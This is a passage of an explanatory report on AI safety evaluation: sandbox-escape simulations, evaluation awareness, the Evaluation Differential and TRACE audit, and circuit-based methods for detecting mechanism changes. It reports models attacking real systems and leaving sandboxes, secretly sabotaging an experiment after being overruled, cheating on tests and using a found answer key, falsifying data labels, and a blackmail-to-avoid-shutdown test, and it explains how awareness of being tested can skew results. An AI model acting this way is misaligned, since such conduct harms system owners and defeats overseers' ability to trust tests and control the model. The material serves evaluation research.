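The models rank very differently in the two simulations. An evaluator with only the sandbox results would have considered Mythos 5.1 the safest model and Sonnet 4.6 the most dangerous. But in the capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6.

A third simulation was based on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. None of these eight models attacked the simulated site, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to hack rewards attacked it in 38% of runs. Anthropic suspects, but has not confirmed, that reward hacking during training is the main reason some models try to leave their sandboxes more often than others.

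Anthropic has several doubts about applying these rates to real settings. The auditor tries to bring out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. Anthropic also doesn't know how often real use combines an impossible task with unclear permission. Finally, in every run with a severely harmful action, the model seemed to believe, correctly, that at least part of the setting was fake. A model that attacks only what it correctly identifies as a simulation is much less dangerous than one that convinces itself that a real target is simulated, but the two are hard to tell apart when the whole setting is simulated.

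Counting real incidents has a different weakness. Anthropic searched about 481 million of its own transcripts and found no other case as severe as these four, but most of those runs presumably didn't combine an unsolvable task with an open internet connection. The low count is therefore little evidence of what models do when both are present.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) urge similar caution about their own simulations in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one scenario, the project lead at an AI company has overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. As the agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Of the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 did so, once. However, the researchers had developed the scenario by repeatedly testing a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that a low rate for another model may only mean they hadn't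 found the version of the scenario that would make it misbehave.

### A different mechanism, or the same one in new conditions?

Anthropic concludes that the incidents were more severe forms of two failings it already knew about: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify its actions, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. This conclusion describes the behaviour, which could come from one mechanism or two.

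The case for a single mechanism starts with training, where many of Anthropic's tasks take place in simulated settings. A model that assumed it was in a simulation whenever it was unsure would usually have been right. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 used this assumption to justify reckless or dishonest actions. If it carried the same habit onto the real internet, it behaved like the CoinRun agent, which kept running to the right after researchers moved the coin. Mythos 5 mostly held back once the explicit statement removed any doubt, which fits this account.

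The case for two mechanisms rests mainly on the gap between 79% and 1%. Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system in isolation. During the long run, some other process may have kept the plan going while the written reasoning only justified it, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku once worked backwards from a user's answer. This would explain why signs that the system was real affected the model's words more than its actions. But a single rule such as "stop only if the target is certainly real" would have the same effect. The reminder's effect also faded over several turns, which looks more like a changing balance between two influences than a sudden switch.

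Anthropic's evidence from inside the model is too weak to settle this. One of its tools translates activations into written descriptions. Mythos 5 referred to a simulation in 234 actions, and in 44 of them (19%) the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this inconclusive, partly because the descriptions can contain made-up content. Even accurate descriptions would not show what controlled the model's actions, and probe scores don't show this either.

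Chat safety training may have taught the reward-hacking models a separate way of behaving that applies only to chat-like prompts. Alternatively, the models may follow one rule everywhere, such as doing whatever seems likely to earn reward, and may have learned from chat training only that good behaviour earns reward in chats. Dubiński and colleagues favour something closer to the first explanation, proposing that fine-tuning creates both general and context-specific tendencies and that repairs mainly remove the general ones. They also cite research which found that planted triggers that switch a model's language largely reuse attention heads the model already uses to represent language. A context-specific tendency could therefore use many of the same components as normal behaviour.

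To answer this question for Mythos 5, researchers would first need short tests in which it refuses to attack real systems. They would look for internal activity that represents the target as real and check that weakening this activity makes the model attack. They could then strengthen the same activity during the long task. If the model stopped attacking, its usual mechanism was probably still working but had received the wrong input. If the activity was already strong and strengthening it had no effect, something else was probably controlling the model's behavior.

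For the reward-hacking models, researchers could look for activity that causes sabotage in agent tasks before the chat training. If the same activity still caused sabotage in agent tasks after that training but was inactive in chats, they could try switching it on in a chat. If the bad behaviour returned, the chat training had probably left the old mechanism in place and only stopped chats from triggering it.

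The chat tests would have been insufficient under either answer. As with the toy assistant, evaluators could have predicted the failures only if they knew which mechanism would run in agent tasks, and chat tests can't show that. Without that knowledge, evaluators have to test the model directly on long agent tasks.

The answer matters more to developers who want to fix the problem, because if one habit causes biased reasoning in many settings, training against it in some of them should help in the others. Anthropic has some evidence of this. It trained an alternative version of Mythos 5 on more varied alignment tasks and tested it in separate simulated scenarios. On a 1 to 10 scale for biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. But improvements can be uneven. Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, attempts to leave the sandbox fell from 59% of runs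 to none, while severely harmful actions in the capture-the-flag exercise fell only from 82% to 33%.

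## Models that recognise tests, and which safety claims survive

Mythos 5 attacked real systems while writing that they were simulated. Safety testing also has the opposite problem, where a model correctly recognises a test and behaves better in it than it would in use. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, whether the model states it or only holds it internally. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers it would "prefer if we were just honest about what's happening".

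A model that recognises a test can switch to a different mechanism. Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, when it noticed that they were oddly specific. It guessed which benchmark they came from, found the answer key and used it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary research questions have no answer key to find. The benchmark score therefore partly measured a method the model couldn't use for ordinary users.

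Most features that could switch a model's mechanism, such as the length or topic of a request, occur both in tests and in use. Evaluators who include enough long requests will see how the model handles them. Test recognition is different because it separates the inputs evaluators gather evidence on from the inputs they apply that evidence to. Suppose the toy assistant used rule A whenever it recognised a test and rule B otherwise. If it recognised every test, no number of tests would reveal rule B, and the hidden-switch bounds would never improve.

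### How often models recognise tests

To detect when a model recognises a test without saying so, Anthropic trained one copy of Claude to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewarded the first copy for descriptions that allowed an accurate reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that these descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The figure was 16% in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, although Claude never stated any suspicion there. It was under 1% in real conversations with users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

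Such descriptions can be wrong, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. The comparison also doesn't separate test recognition from subject matter, because both tests involve code and many real conversations don't. Comparing the tests with real coding sessions would be fairer.

Newer models show more awareness of being tested, though the figures for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models measure different things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes deception and sabotage tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning expressed awareness in 41.1% of samples at very high reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability tools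 linked awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models.

A simple model shows how much these rates could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves at a fixed rate when it doesn't recognise a test and never misbehaves when it does. Let q_T be the share of tests it recognises and q_D the share of real inputs it mistakes for tests. Then

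measured rate / rate in use = (1 − q_T) / (1 − q_D)

If q_D is 1% and the model recognises 16% of tests, the rate in use would be about 1.2 times the measured rate. If it recognises 50.6%, the rate in use would be twice the measured rate. These corrections are fairly small, but they depend on recognition being unrelated to temptation. A model might recognise only the 5% of tests that offer a good opportunity to misbehave. If it behaved well in all of those and had no reason to misbehave in the others, the measured rate would be zero regardless of how often it misbehaved in use.

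In a simulated research task run by Apollo, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra recognised a random half of its runs as tests and falsified no labels in those, its rate in the other half would still be only about 0.34%. Recognition could explain most of the difference between the models only if it occurred mainly in runs where Astra would otherwise have falsified labels. Apollo had little time for testing and considers the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence either way.

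### Changing the awareness and keeping the task

To find out whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change the recognition while keeping the task the same. OpenAI and Apollo did this with models they had trained against scheming, or covert behaviour that works against the people a model serves. As Vishwarupe and colleagues describe the results, the training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test, and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. At least part of the improvement therefore depended on the models' awareness of being tested.

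Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested gives evidence about whether that awareness causes its behaviour, which rates of recognition can't provide. However, even with the awareness suppressed, a scheming test differs from ordinary use in its setting and in the incentives to scheme, so its result isn't an estimate of how often the model schemes in ordinary use.

Results from open models are less consistent. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They gave 35 of them harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, each in its original form and with four added framings, and used a language model to judge how often the models complied.

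| Framing | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Original request | 18.0% |
| Academic | 18.1% |
| Hypothetical situation | 18.1% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |
| This is a real situation | 12.2% |

The models complied less when told that a situation was real, and slightly less than when told about a grader. If they were behaving well only for graders, we would expect them to comply more when told that a situation was real. But users seldom say this, so the statement itself may act as a warning.

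Some effects were much larger than the averages. Qwen2-7B complied 30.1 percentage points more often when the request was framed as hypothetical. But only 21 of the 140 differences between a model's original and reframed results were statistically significant. That count also depended on the judge, since a keyword search on the same answers found only one significant difference.

Nayan and colleagues ran a larger comparison on one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with 2,587 pairs of real and hypothetical requests. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% when the request was hypothetical. Compliance hardly changed (11.2% and 11.4%), because the drop in refusals was mostly offset by a rise in ambiguous answers. An evaluator who counted only refusals would have seen a bigger loss of safety than one who counted harmful answers.

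They also shifted Llama-3.1-8B's activations along a direction that separates tests from deployment. Shifting them towards "evaluation" made attacks succeed more often, and shifting them towards "deployment" made attacks succeed less often, by up to 7.5 percentage points. Random directions had no such effect. In this model, treating a prompt as a test made behaviour less safe. Evaluators therefore can't assume that awareness of a test always makes a model behave more safely, and they need to measure whether it makes behaviour more or less safe, as well as by how much.

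### Several abilities under one name

Evidence that a model recognises a test can appear in its answers, in its activations, or in neither. Nayan and colleagues asked the 37 models to classify chat transcripts as tests or real use, and 24 did better than chance. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Within a model family, instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17. A tenfold increase in parameters raised it by about 0.07.

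Much of the models' ability to recognise tests came from recognising formatting. In a second dataset, some test questions looked like casual chat and some real requests looked like benchmark questions. The best AUROC fell to 0.622 on this dataset, and Gemma-2-9B's fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Gemma had been labelling almost anything in benchmark format as a test. Evaluators could fool such a model by changing the format, but not one that recognises the situation itself.

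The models' activations contained more information than their answers did. On another set of questions, rewording cut Gemma's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original wording still had an AUROC of at least 0.98. A model that fails to identify a test when asked may therefore still represent the difference internally.

Across the models, only one of the 15 correlations between six measures of awareness and its effects was significant. Models that were better at spotting tests were less affected by the framing of harmful requests (ρ = −0.79), and model size didn't explain this. A statement such as "this model has low evaluation awareness" therefore means little unless it names the measure. The correlation also gives some reason to doubt that better recognition must make behaviour less consistent.

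### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues define a quantity that evaluators could use without first settling what awareness is. The Evaluation Differential (ED) of a behaviour is its average score in test-like contexts minus its average score in deployment-like contexts, on the same tasks:

ED = P_T − P_D

For example, if a model deletes files without permission in 2% of test-like runs and 5% of deployment-like ones, the ED is −3 percentage points. Each behaviour has its own ED, and the scoring must be the same in both contexts. Otherwise, stricter grading in one context could be mistaken for a change in the model's behaviour.

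An average over both contexts cannot reveal the ED. To prove this, Vishwarupe and colleagues construct two models. For a property such as refusing harmful requests, their scores could be:

| | Test-like contexts | Deployment-like contexts | Average | ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 points |
| Model 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

If half the inputs come from each context, both models average 50%, so nobody can work out the ED from the average alone, even with more samples.

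Ordinary benchmarks contain only test-like contexts, where these two models would score 100% and 50%, so an evaluator could easily tell them apart. But such a benchmark wouldn't distinguish model 1 from a model that refuses everywhere, since both would score 100%. Either way, the evaluator needs separate results from deployment-like contexts.

The ED matters most for claims that a risk is below some limit. In the paper's worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. Other evidence suggests that tests suppress scheming, with an ED of −20 points. The rate in use would then be 5% − (−20 points) = 25%, which exceeds the limit. The claim holds only if the ED is −5 points or higher. By the earlier calculation, test recognition unrelated to temptation would have to prevent scheming in 80% of tests to produce the 20-point gap.

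Most of the work is estimating the ED, because the subtraction is trivial once the ED is known. If evaluators measure the ED by observing the model in deployment-like contexts, they already have the 25% and don't need to subtract anything. If they take it from an experiment that suppressed test awareness, as the example suggests, they assume that ordinary use resembles a test without that awareness.

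Vishwarupe and colleagues also divide the ED by the typical variation in scores so that evaluators can compare different behaviours. However, normalising the ED this way can make rare harms look unimportant. If a model never causes a harm in tests but causes it in 1% of runs in use, the normalised value is only about −0.14, conventionally a small effect. They sensibly ask auditors to report the raw difference as well.

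### Four classes of safety claim

A nonzero ED weakens some claims more than others. The paper sorts them into four classes, illustrated here with one safety claim each.

| Class | Claim | What evaluators can still say |
|---|---|---|
| ED-stable | "The model can attack software that others rely on." | It did so under the tested conditions |
| ED-degraded | "The model gives flattering answers 10% of the time." | The rate was 10% in the test and may differ in use |
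| ED-inverted | "The model schemes in at most 10% of tasks." | The rate was below 10% in the test, but not in use |
| ED-undetermined | "The model won't blackmail anyone to avoid being shut down." | It didn't do so in the test, and its behaviour in use is unknown |

Claims about what a model can do survive even when the model suspects it is being tested. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, which makes it harder to predict what it would do on the real internet. The runs are still evidence that it can carry out such attacks.

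A test result can also be a stable upper bound if the test is known to make the behaviour more likely. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly judges to be fake, its attack rate in the simulation overstates the real danger. The institute doesn't yet know whether Astra is this selective, and the Claude incidents are a reason not to assume it is.

Degraded claims are those about how often something happens. The institute also found that whether a prompt was worded as a question made a 24-point difference to sycophancy, which needn't involve the model recognising a test. An evaluator who knows the direction of the difference can still give an upper or lower bound on the rate.

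The scheming example is inverted because the evidence puts the true rate on the opposite side of the limit from the one claimed. The paper predicts inversion mainly for behaviour that a model has reason to suppress when it recognises a test, such as deception or hiding its abilities. It calls the destructive-coding claim a candidate for inversion based on the 16% recognition rate. This seems premature, and "undetermined" would fit better until someone measures how Claude's destructive actions differ when it does and doesn't recognise a test.

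Claims are undetermined when evaluators can't estimate the ED. They may lack access to the model or the budget for more runs, or the task may exist only as a test. Anthropic's blackmail test is probably an example, because it is hard to find ordinary conversations to compare it with. In the test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and also learns something compromising about the engineer. In some runs where Claude did not blackmail the engineer and stated no suspicion, the internal descriptions still referred to "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

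### The TRACE audit

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit called TRACE, short for Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation, which produces a restricted claim instead of a new score. Suppose a developer claims that its coding agent deletes files without permission in at most 1% of tasks. The audit would proceed as follows:

1. **Define the claim.** The auditor quotes it and specifies the behaviour, the scoring rule, the limit, the model version and the intended use.
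2. **Check the contexts.** The auditor builds test-like and deployment-like versions of the tasks. Independent raters try to tell them apart, and the auditor lists the cues that distinguish them, such as unusually tidy folders. If no credible deployment-like version is possible, the claim is undetermined.
3. **See what evidence is available.** An outside auditor may have only the agent's actions and statements. With the developer's help, the auditor may also be able to look for recognition in the activations.
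4. **Replay the tasks and remove cues.** The auditor runs the same model version in the deployment-like contexts and estimates the ED with its uncertainty. The auditor then removes cues one at a time to see which of them affect deletions.
5. **Restrict the claim.** If deletions occur in 0.5% of test-like runs and 3% of deployment-like ones, the developer withdraws the 1% claim for deployment. The report prints the original and restricted claims side by side.

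This audit examines behaviour before activations because safety claims concern what the model does. This order also lets outsiders carry out most of the steps. Removing cues one at a time can miss some that matter, because if tidy folders and fictional company names are each enough for the model to recognise a test, it will still recognise the test when only one is removed. The auditor should therefore also try removing all the suspected cues together.

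The paper applies the framework to published incidents but doesn't carry out a new audit. It concludes that the training in the OpenAI and Apollo work reduced covert actions in the reported tests, but reasonably adds that these tests alone can't show that the reduction would last in deployment. No one has yet tested whether auditors can estimate an ED precisely enough to decide real claims.

### How far behaviour can differ

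A model can behave differently in tests and in use only if something tells it which one it is in. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, turns this idea into a formal bound. A regime R is either evaluation or deployment, and the model sees an interaction Z, including the prompt and any earlier messages. A regime-dependent policy is a rule for choosing actions that uses clues about R. The Policy Risk Gap Δ is the absolute difference in average harm between the regimes. If B is the greatest possible harm, then

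Δ ≤ B√(2I(Z; R))

I(Z; R) is mutual information, which measures how much the interaction reveals about the regime. The model learns about the regime only through Z, so its actions can't carry more information about R than Z does. If its actions carry little, the model must choose each action about equally often in both regimes, so the average harm must be nearly the same too.

If tests and use look identical, I is zero and so is the gap. If the two are equally common and fully distinguishable, I is about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). The formula then gives a limit of 1.18B, which exceeds the largest possible gap and so rules nothing out. The formula guarantees a gap of at most 10% of B only if I is 0.005 or less. At that level, even the best possible detector could correctly tell tests from use only about 55% of the time.

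The proof works only if the same action causes the same harm in both regimes, but the paper's definitions let the harm depend on the regime. Suppose an agent can't tell a disposable test environment from a company's server, and deletes every file in both. Then I is zero, but the deletion causes no harm in the test and severe harm on the server. Evaluators can avoid this problem by scoring each test action as if it had happened in real use.

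Santos-Grueiro also tries to make models "regime-blind". During training, a probe on the final layer learns to identify the regime, while the model learns to do its task and make the probe fail. The experiments used one Qwen model and one Llama model, and covered three failures, each triggered by a cue. For example, one model agreed that the Earth is flat when the prompt gave it a flat-earther persona, and another wrote insecure code when the prompt contained a certain year. The training could suppress the failures without a measurable loss on the intended tasks.

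The probe's accuracy was a poor guide to whether the training had worked. On the flat-Earth task, its accuracy fell towards chance while the Qwen model still gave the false answer, and the model stopped giving that answer only under about twice as much training pressure. On the insecure-code task, the failure disappeared although the probe could still identify the regime. The experiments also measured each failure on a fixed prompt, so a drop in the failure rate from 100% to 0% may reflect a change in a single answer. Real tests contain many cues, and a developer would have to know which ones to train against.

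### Finding a credible stand-in for deployment

The Evaluation Differential requires a condition that resembles real use. Anything evaluators build is still a test, so their best option is to make it so realistic that the model can't distinguish it from real use. TRACE's raters compare the test-like and deployment-like versions, but an auditor also needs to compare the deployment-like version with real use.

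OpenAI made that comparison when it replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, much as it had replayed ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4. Another model simulated the tool responses. A judge shown the original and simulated versions together mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI considers the judge's result more informative than the difference in awareness rates because several models had produced the original traffic.

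This stand-in is impressive by the standard of most safety tests, but Santos-Grueiro's argument can't give a useful guarantee from it. Even if no detector could beat the judge's 57.4% accuracy, the argument would show only that the rate of a harmful behaviour differs by at most about 15 percentage points between the stand-in and real use. OpenAI's monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in only 0.063% of Astra's runs, so a far smaller difference would matter.

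Replaying past sessions also works only for situations that have occurred. Evaluators can use it to estimate how often a coding agent uses a password without permission. It is harder to estimate whether a model would sabotage its developer when given a rare chance, because the records may contain no such chance. If evaluators add one, they may also add a cue that lets the model recognise the test.

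A developer who decides what counts as deployment could choose a mild stand-in for it, find no differential and publish a reassuring claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore want outsiders to be able to challenge the choice, and they recommend trying several stand-ins when a model has many uses. For some claims, every stand-in may be unconvincing, and the correct result is then "undetermined".

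### Recognition without a change in behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would elsewhere. cheema calls this evaluation invariance, and Anthropic encourages it in its published principles for Claude. If a model achieved it, evaluators could trust its test results however often it recognised a test.

OpenAI distinguishes between thinking about a test and acting on the thought. It calls any reasoning about graders, rewards or monitors "metagaming". "Oversight gaming" is the narrower case in which the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. OpenAI identifies both by having another model read the model's written reasoning, and acknowledges that this method doesn't establish cause.

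The coding simulation provides some evidence that test awareness doesn't explain Astra's improvement. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model expressed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. If awareness explained the whole gap, Astra would otherwise have received 39 more flags in the roughly 5,200 runs where it expressed awareness. That would be a rate of 0.75% in those runs, about 12 times Astra's overall rate.

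This calculation can't account for awareness that Astra didn't express. Some of the difference could also be misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitor failed to flag, because it judged misbehaviour from the written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Comparing the models' actions alone would help to check this.

The available figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 don't show how awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. Anthropic's scoring rule counts a transcript only when awareness shapes a choice, so the 43% implies some effect. But the model could have behaved better, taken more risks because it believed nothing was real, or changed something harmless. cheema objects that the system card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

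The clearest recent comparison is small, and its author calls it tentative. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. For half of the comparison, peralice began the prompt with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
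|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.1 hardly changed, which supports the view that a model can know it is being tested without changing its behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated 27 percentage points less often when told about the test. The version without the line was still an obvious test, so this difference isn't a full Evaluation Differential. If Fable 5.2 sometimes recognised the test without being told, its cheating rate in real work of this kind could be higher than 34%. peralice also found that Fable 5.2 cheated on a task from a public benchmark whose flaws were accidental, though this was a single task.

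Announcing a test made little difference to Fable 5.1 but a larger one to its successor, so an evaluator who had tested only Fable 5.1 could reasonably have reached the wrong conclusion about the successor.

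## How evaluators can detect a change of mechanism

Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when the prompt announced a test. This doesn't show whether the announcement switched the model to another mechanism or gave the same mechanism different information. Evaluators can use several methods to look for a switch directly. Most require the model's weights (the learned numbers that define the network), but some require only its outputs.

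| Method | What evaluators need | What they compute |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering by mechanism | Weights and a mixed set of prompts | Groups of prompts for which the same connections matter |
| Circuit stability | Weights and prompts already sorted into regions | How similar the important connections are across regions |
| Circuit Shift Score | Weights, familiar inputs and a batch of new ones | How much the important connections have changed |
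| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Weights and a trusted set of inputs | How unusual the model's processing of each new input is |
| Paired inputs and resampling | Outputs | Whether one change to the input or transcript changes the result |
| Error curves | Outputs on problems of graded difficulty | Whether accuracy falls smoothly or suddenly |

### Sorting prompts by the connections they use

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted photographs by the computation a classifier used to label the objects in them. For each photo, they made a heatmap of how much each part contributed to the label, and then they clustered the heatmaps. Some heatmaps for horse photos were brightest in a corner that contained a source tag. About a fifth of the horse photos had such a tag, and the classifier had learned to rely on it. When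 the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse. Its test accuracy had not revealed this reliance, because the test photos had the same tags.

Rai and colleagues apply a similar idea to the connections inside a language model. To keep a circuit search from averaging two mechanisms together, their method, DCD-Cluster, sorts the prompts first:

1. **Score the connections.** For each prompt, the researchers estimate how much each connection contributes to the model's preference for the right answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gives about a million scores per prompt.
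2. **Simplify the scores.** They mark the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the prompt's total score, and ignore differences within that set. They then compress the resulting list of ones and zeros to 20 numbers.
3. **Cluster the prompts.** A standard algorithm, k-means, puts prompts with similar numbers in the same group.
4. **Find a circuit for each cluster.** This step uses an ordinary circuit search.
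5. **Cross-test the circuits.** The researchers measure how faithful each circuit is on held-out prompts of every kind.

If a connection matters on only 10% of prompts, clustering should put those prompts in their own group, where averaging would no longer hide the connection.

The method worked well when the prompts came from different tasks. In a test on GPT-2 small, the researchers mixed Mary-and-John sentences with repeated sequences. DCD-Cluster produced seven clusters, each containing prompts from only one task. The circuits from the sequence clusters were highly faithful on sequences but had near-zero faithfulness on almost all Mary-and-John sentences. The circuits from the Mary-and-John clusters showed the reverse. When the researchers divided the same prompts at random, every group contained both tasks and every circuit worked on both.

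Results within a single task were weaker. In seven pairs of variants, the circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. DCD-Cluster largely separated the two variants in all seven, but cross-testing the circuits showed a clear division in only four, compared with two for random groups. For the 129 pairs whose circuits transferred in at least one direction, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

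The within-task tests also relied on information an evaluator wouldn't have. The researchers set the number of clusters to the number of variants they had written, because the automatic choice produced too many. K-means will divide any set of prompts into the specified number of groups, even if the model uses the same mechanism on all of them. Rai and colleagues therefore describe the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, and they leave open how to assign a new prompt to a cluster.

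Evaluators can correct some of these mistakes by testing each cluster's circuit on the other clusters' prompts. If two clusters' circuits work equally well on each other's prompts, an evaluator has little reason to keep the clusters separate. The seven GPT-2 clusters are strong evidence that the model handles the two tasks differently, but weak evidence that it uses seven mechanisms.

### Measuring how consistent a circuit is

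When evaluators already have regions in mind, such as short and long sums, they can skip the clustering and compare the regions directly. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, defines a measure for this. For a region s, each connection e has the score

c_s(e) = average of [error without e − error with e]

These scores form a "soft circuit", which keeps every connection and records how much it matters. To compare two regions, Sun ranks the connections by score in each and calculates the correlation between the rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. A model is ε-circuit stable if the average correlation between two randomly drawn regions exceeds ε for every way the researcher considers of dividing the task into regions.

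Sun draws regions in proportion to how common they are, so the average correlation can hide a different mechanism on rare inputs. Suppose a model uses one set of connections on 99% of inputs and an unrelated set on the other 1%, so the correlation is 1 within each region and 0 between the two. Two random draws land in different regions only 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 2% of the time, so the average correlation is 0.98. The model would look almost perfectly stable even if the 1% contained all the dangerous requests. Evaluators should report the correlation for each pair of regions as well as the average.

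The first of Sun's three case studies uses Gemma-2-2b and the same 64 classes of addition problem that had formed three groups in the earlier work on attention heads. Using more than 79,000 connections and a correlation threshold of 0.6, Sun found about five groups, including separate groups for sums in which the first number is longer and sums in which the second is longer. The model's accuracy also depended on which number was longer. Although order makes no difference to a sum, swapping the lengths of the two numbers changed accuracy by more than 20% in some cases.

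The number of groups depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4, all 64 classes form a single group, and most of the groups appear as the threshold rises from 0.58 to 0.79. We can therefore infer little from the figure of five about how many algorithms Gemma has. The groups also looked distinct in a separate visual map of the circuits, which doesn't use the threshold.

In the second study, Microsoft's phi-1.5 evaluated logical expressions. Adding parentheses to an expression such as "not not True" never changes its value, but the model's important connections changed and its accuracy fell by 40%. In expressions that combine "not" with "and", parentheses can change the value, so a good model should respond to them. The connections also changed for these expressions, but accuracy remained stable. Evaluators therefore have to know whether the difference between two regions should matter before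 they treat a low correlation as a sign of failure.

The third study used statements about sport, such as "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown", which is false because Cazorla played soccer. Sun divided the statements into five random groups and found that when Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B wrote out their reasoning, their circuits were more consistent across the groups and their answers were more accurate. But random groups contain roughly the same mix of statements, so this experiment measures how much the circuit varies between samples and can't show whether a model uses different circuits for different kinds of statement.

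The methods in all three studies can also count two versions of one algorithm as two algorithms. Sun acknowledges this and prefers models without such duplication, on the grounds that simpler models tend to generalize better. That preference may be sensible when choosing between models, but an evaluator checking whether a finding carries over needs to know whether the duplicates behave alike. Makou and colleagues found that structurally different copying circuits usually behaved alike.

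### Predicting accuracy from a change in the circuit

The Circuit Shift Score measures whether a deployed model's circuit has changed enough to suggest a loss of accuracy. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Inside-Out* for vision transformers, which apply the architecture behind language models to images. According to a summary of the paper, they remove each connection and measure how much the model's output probabilities change, both on familiar images and on a batch of new ones. They then calculate the distance between the two sets of scores. The best version compares rankings, as Sun does. The new images don't need labels because the scores depend only on the model's outputs.

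To evaluate the score, the researchers checked how well it predicted the order of a model's accuracy on different batches of new images. The same summary gives these rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect prediction:

| Images | New batches | Circuit Shift Score | Best rival measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches, then photos, cartoons and paintings | 9 | 0.983 | 0.617 |
| Satellite images from later years | 10 | 0.750 | 0.717 |
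| Tissue slides from other patients and hospitals | 34 | 0.807 | 0.273 |
| Photos with blur, snow and other changes | 27 | 0.961 | 0.957 |

The score's advantage over the best rival was 34.1 percentage points, averaged over these datasets and three measures of correlation. Most of it came from the sketches and the tissue slides. The sketch result is less impressive than it looks because, according to the supplement to *Inside-Out*, the nine batches are random thirds of just three collections: photos, cartoons and paintings. A measure could get a high correlation just by putting those three collections in the right order.

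To choose an alarm threshold, the researchers apply 39 artificial distortions to images with known labels. They find the distortion that brings accuracy closest to the lowest acceptable level and use its Circuit Shift Score as the threshold. This assumes that real changes affect the circuit in roughly the same way as fog, noise or a cartoon filter. The score also describes a whole batch, so a mechanism that runs on 1% of the images would hardly affect it.

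A related measure separates two ways in which a circuit can go wrong. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, find a separate circuit for each label and compare these circuits across kinds of image. Their Circuit Alignment Score is the average similarity between circuits for the same label minus the average similarity between circuits for different labels. For a refusal test, the labels could be "refuse" and "comply". In an invented example, these similarities might be:

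| | Refuse, in tasks | Comply, in tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuse, in chats** | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **Comply, in chats** | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The score is then (0.9 + 0.7)/2 − (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.55. It falls if the refusal circuit changes between settings or if the refusal and compliance circuits become harder to tell apart. The full table shows which of these happened.

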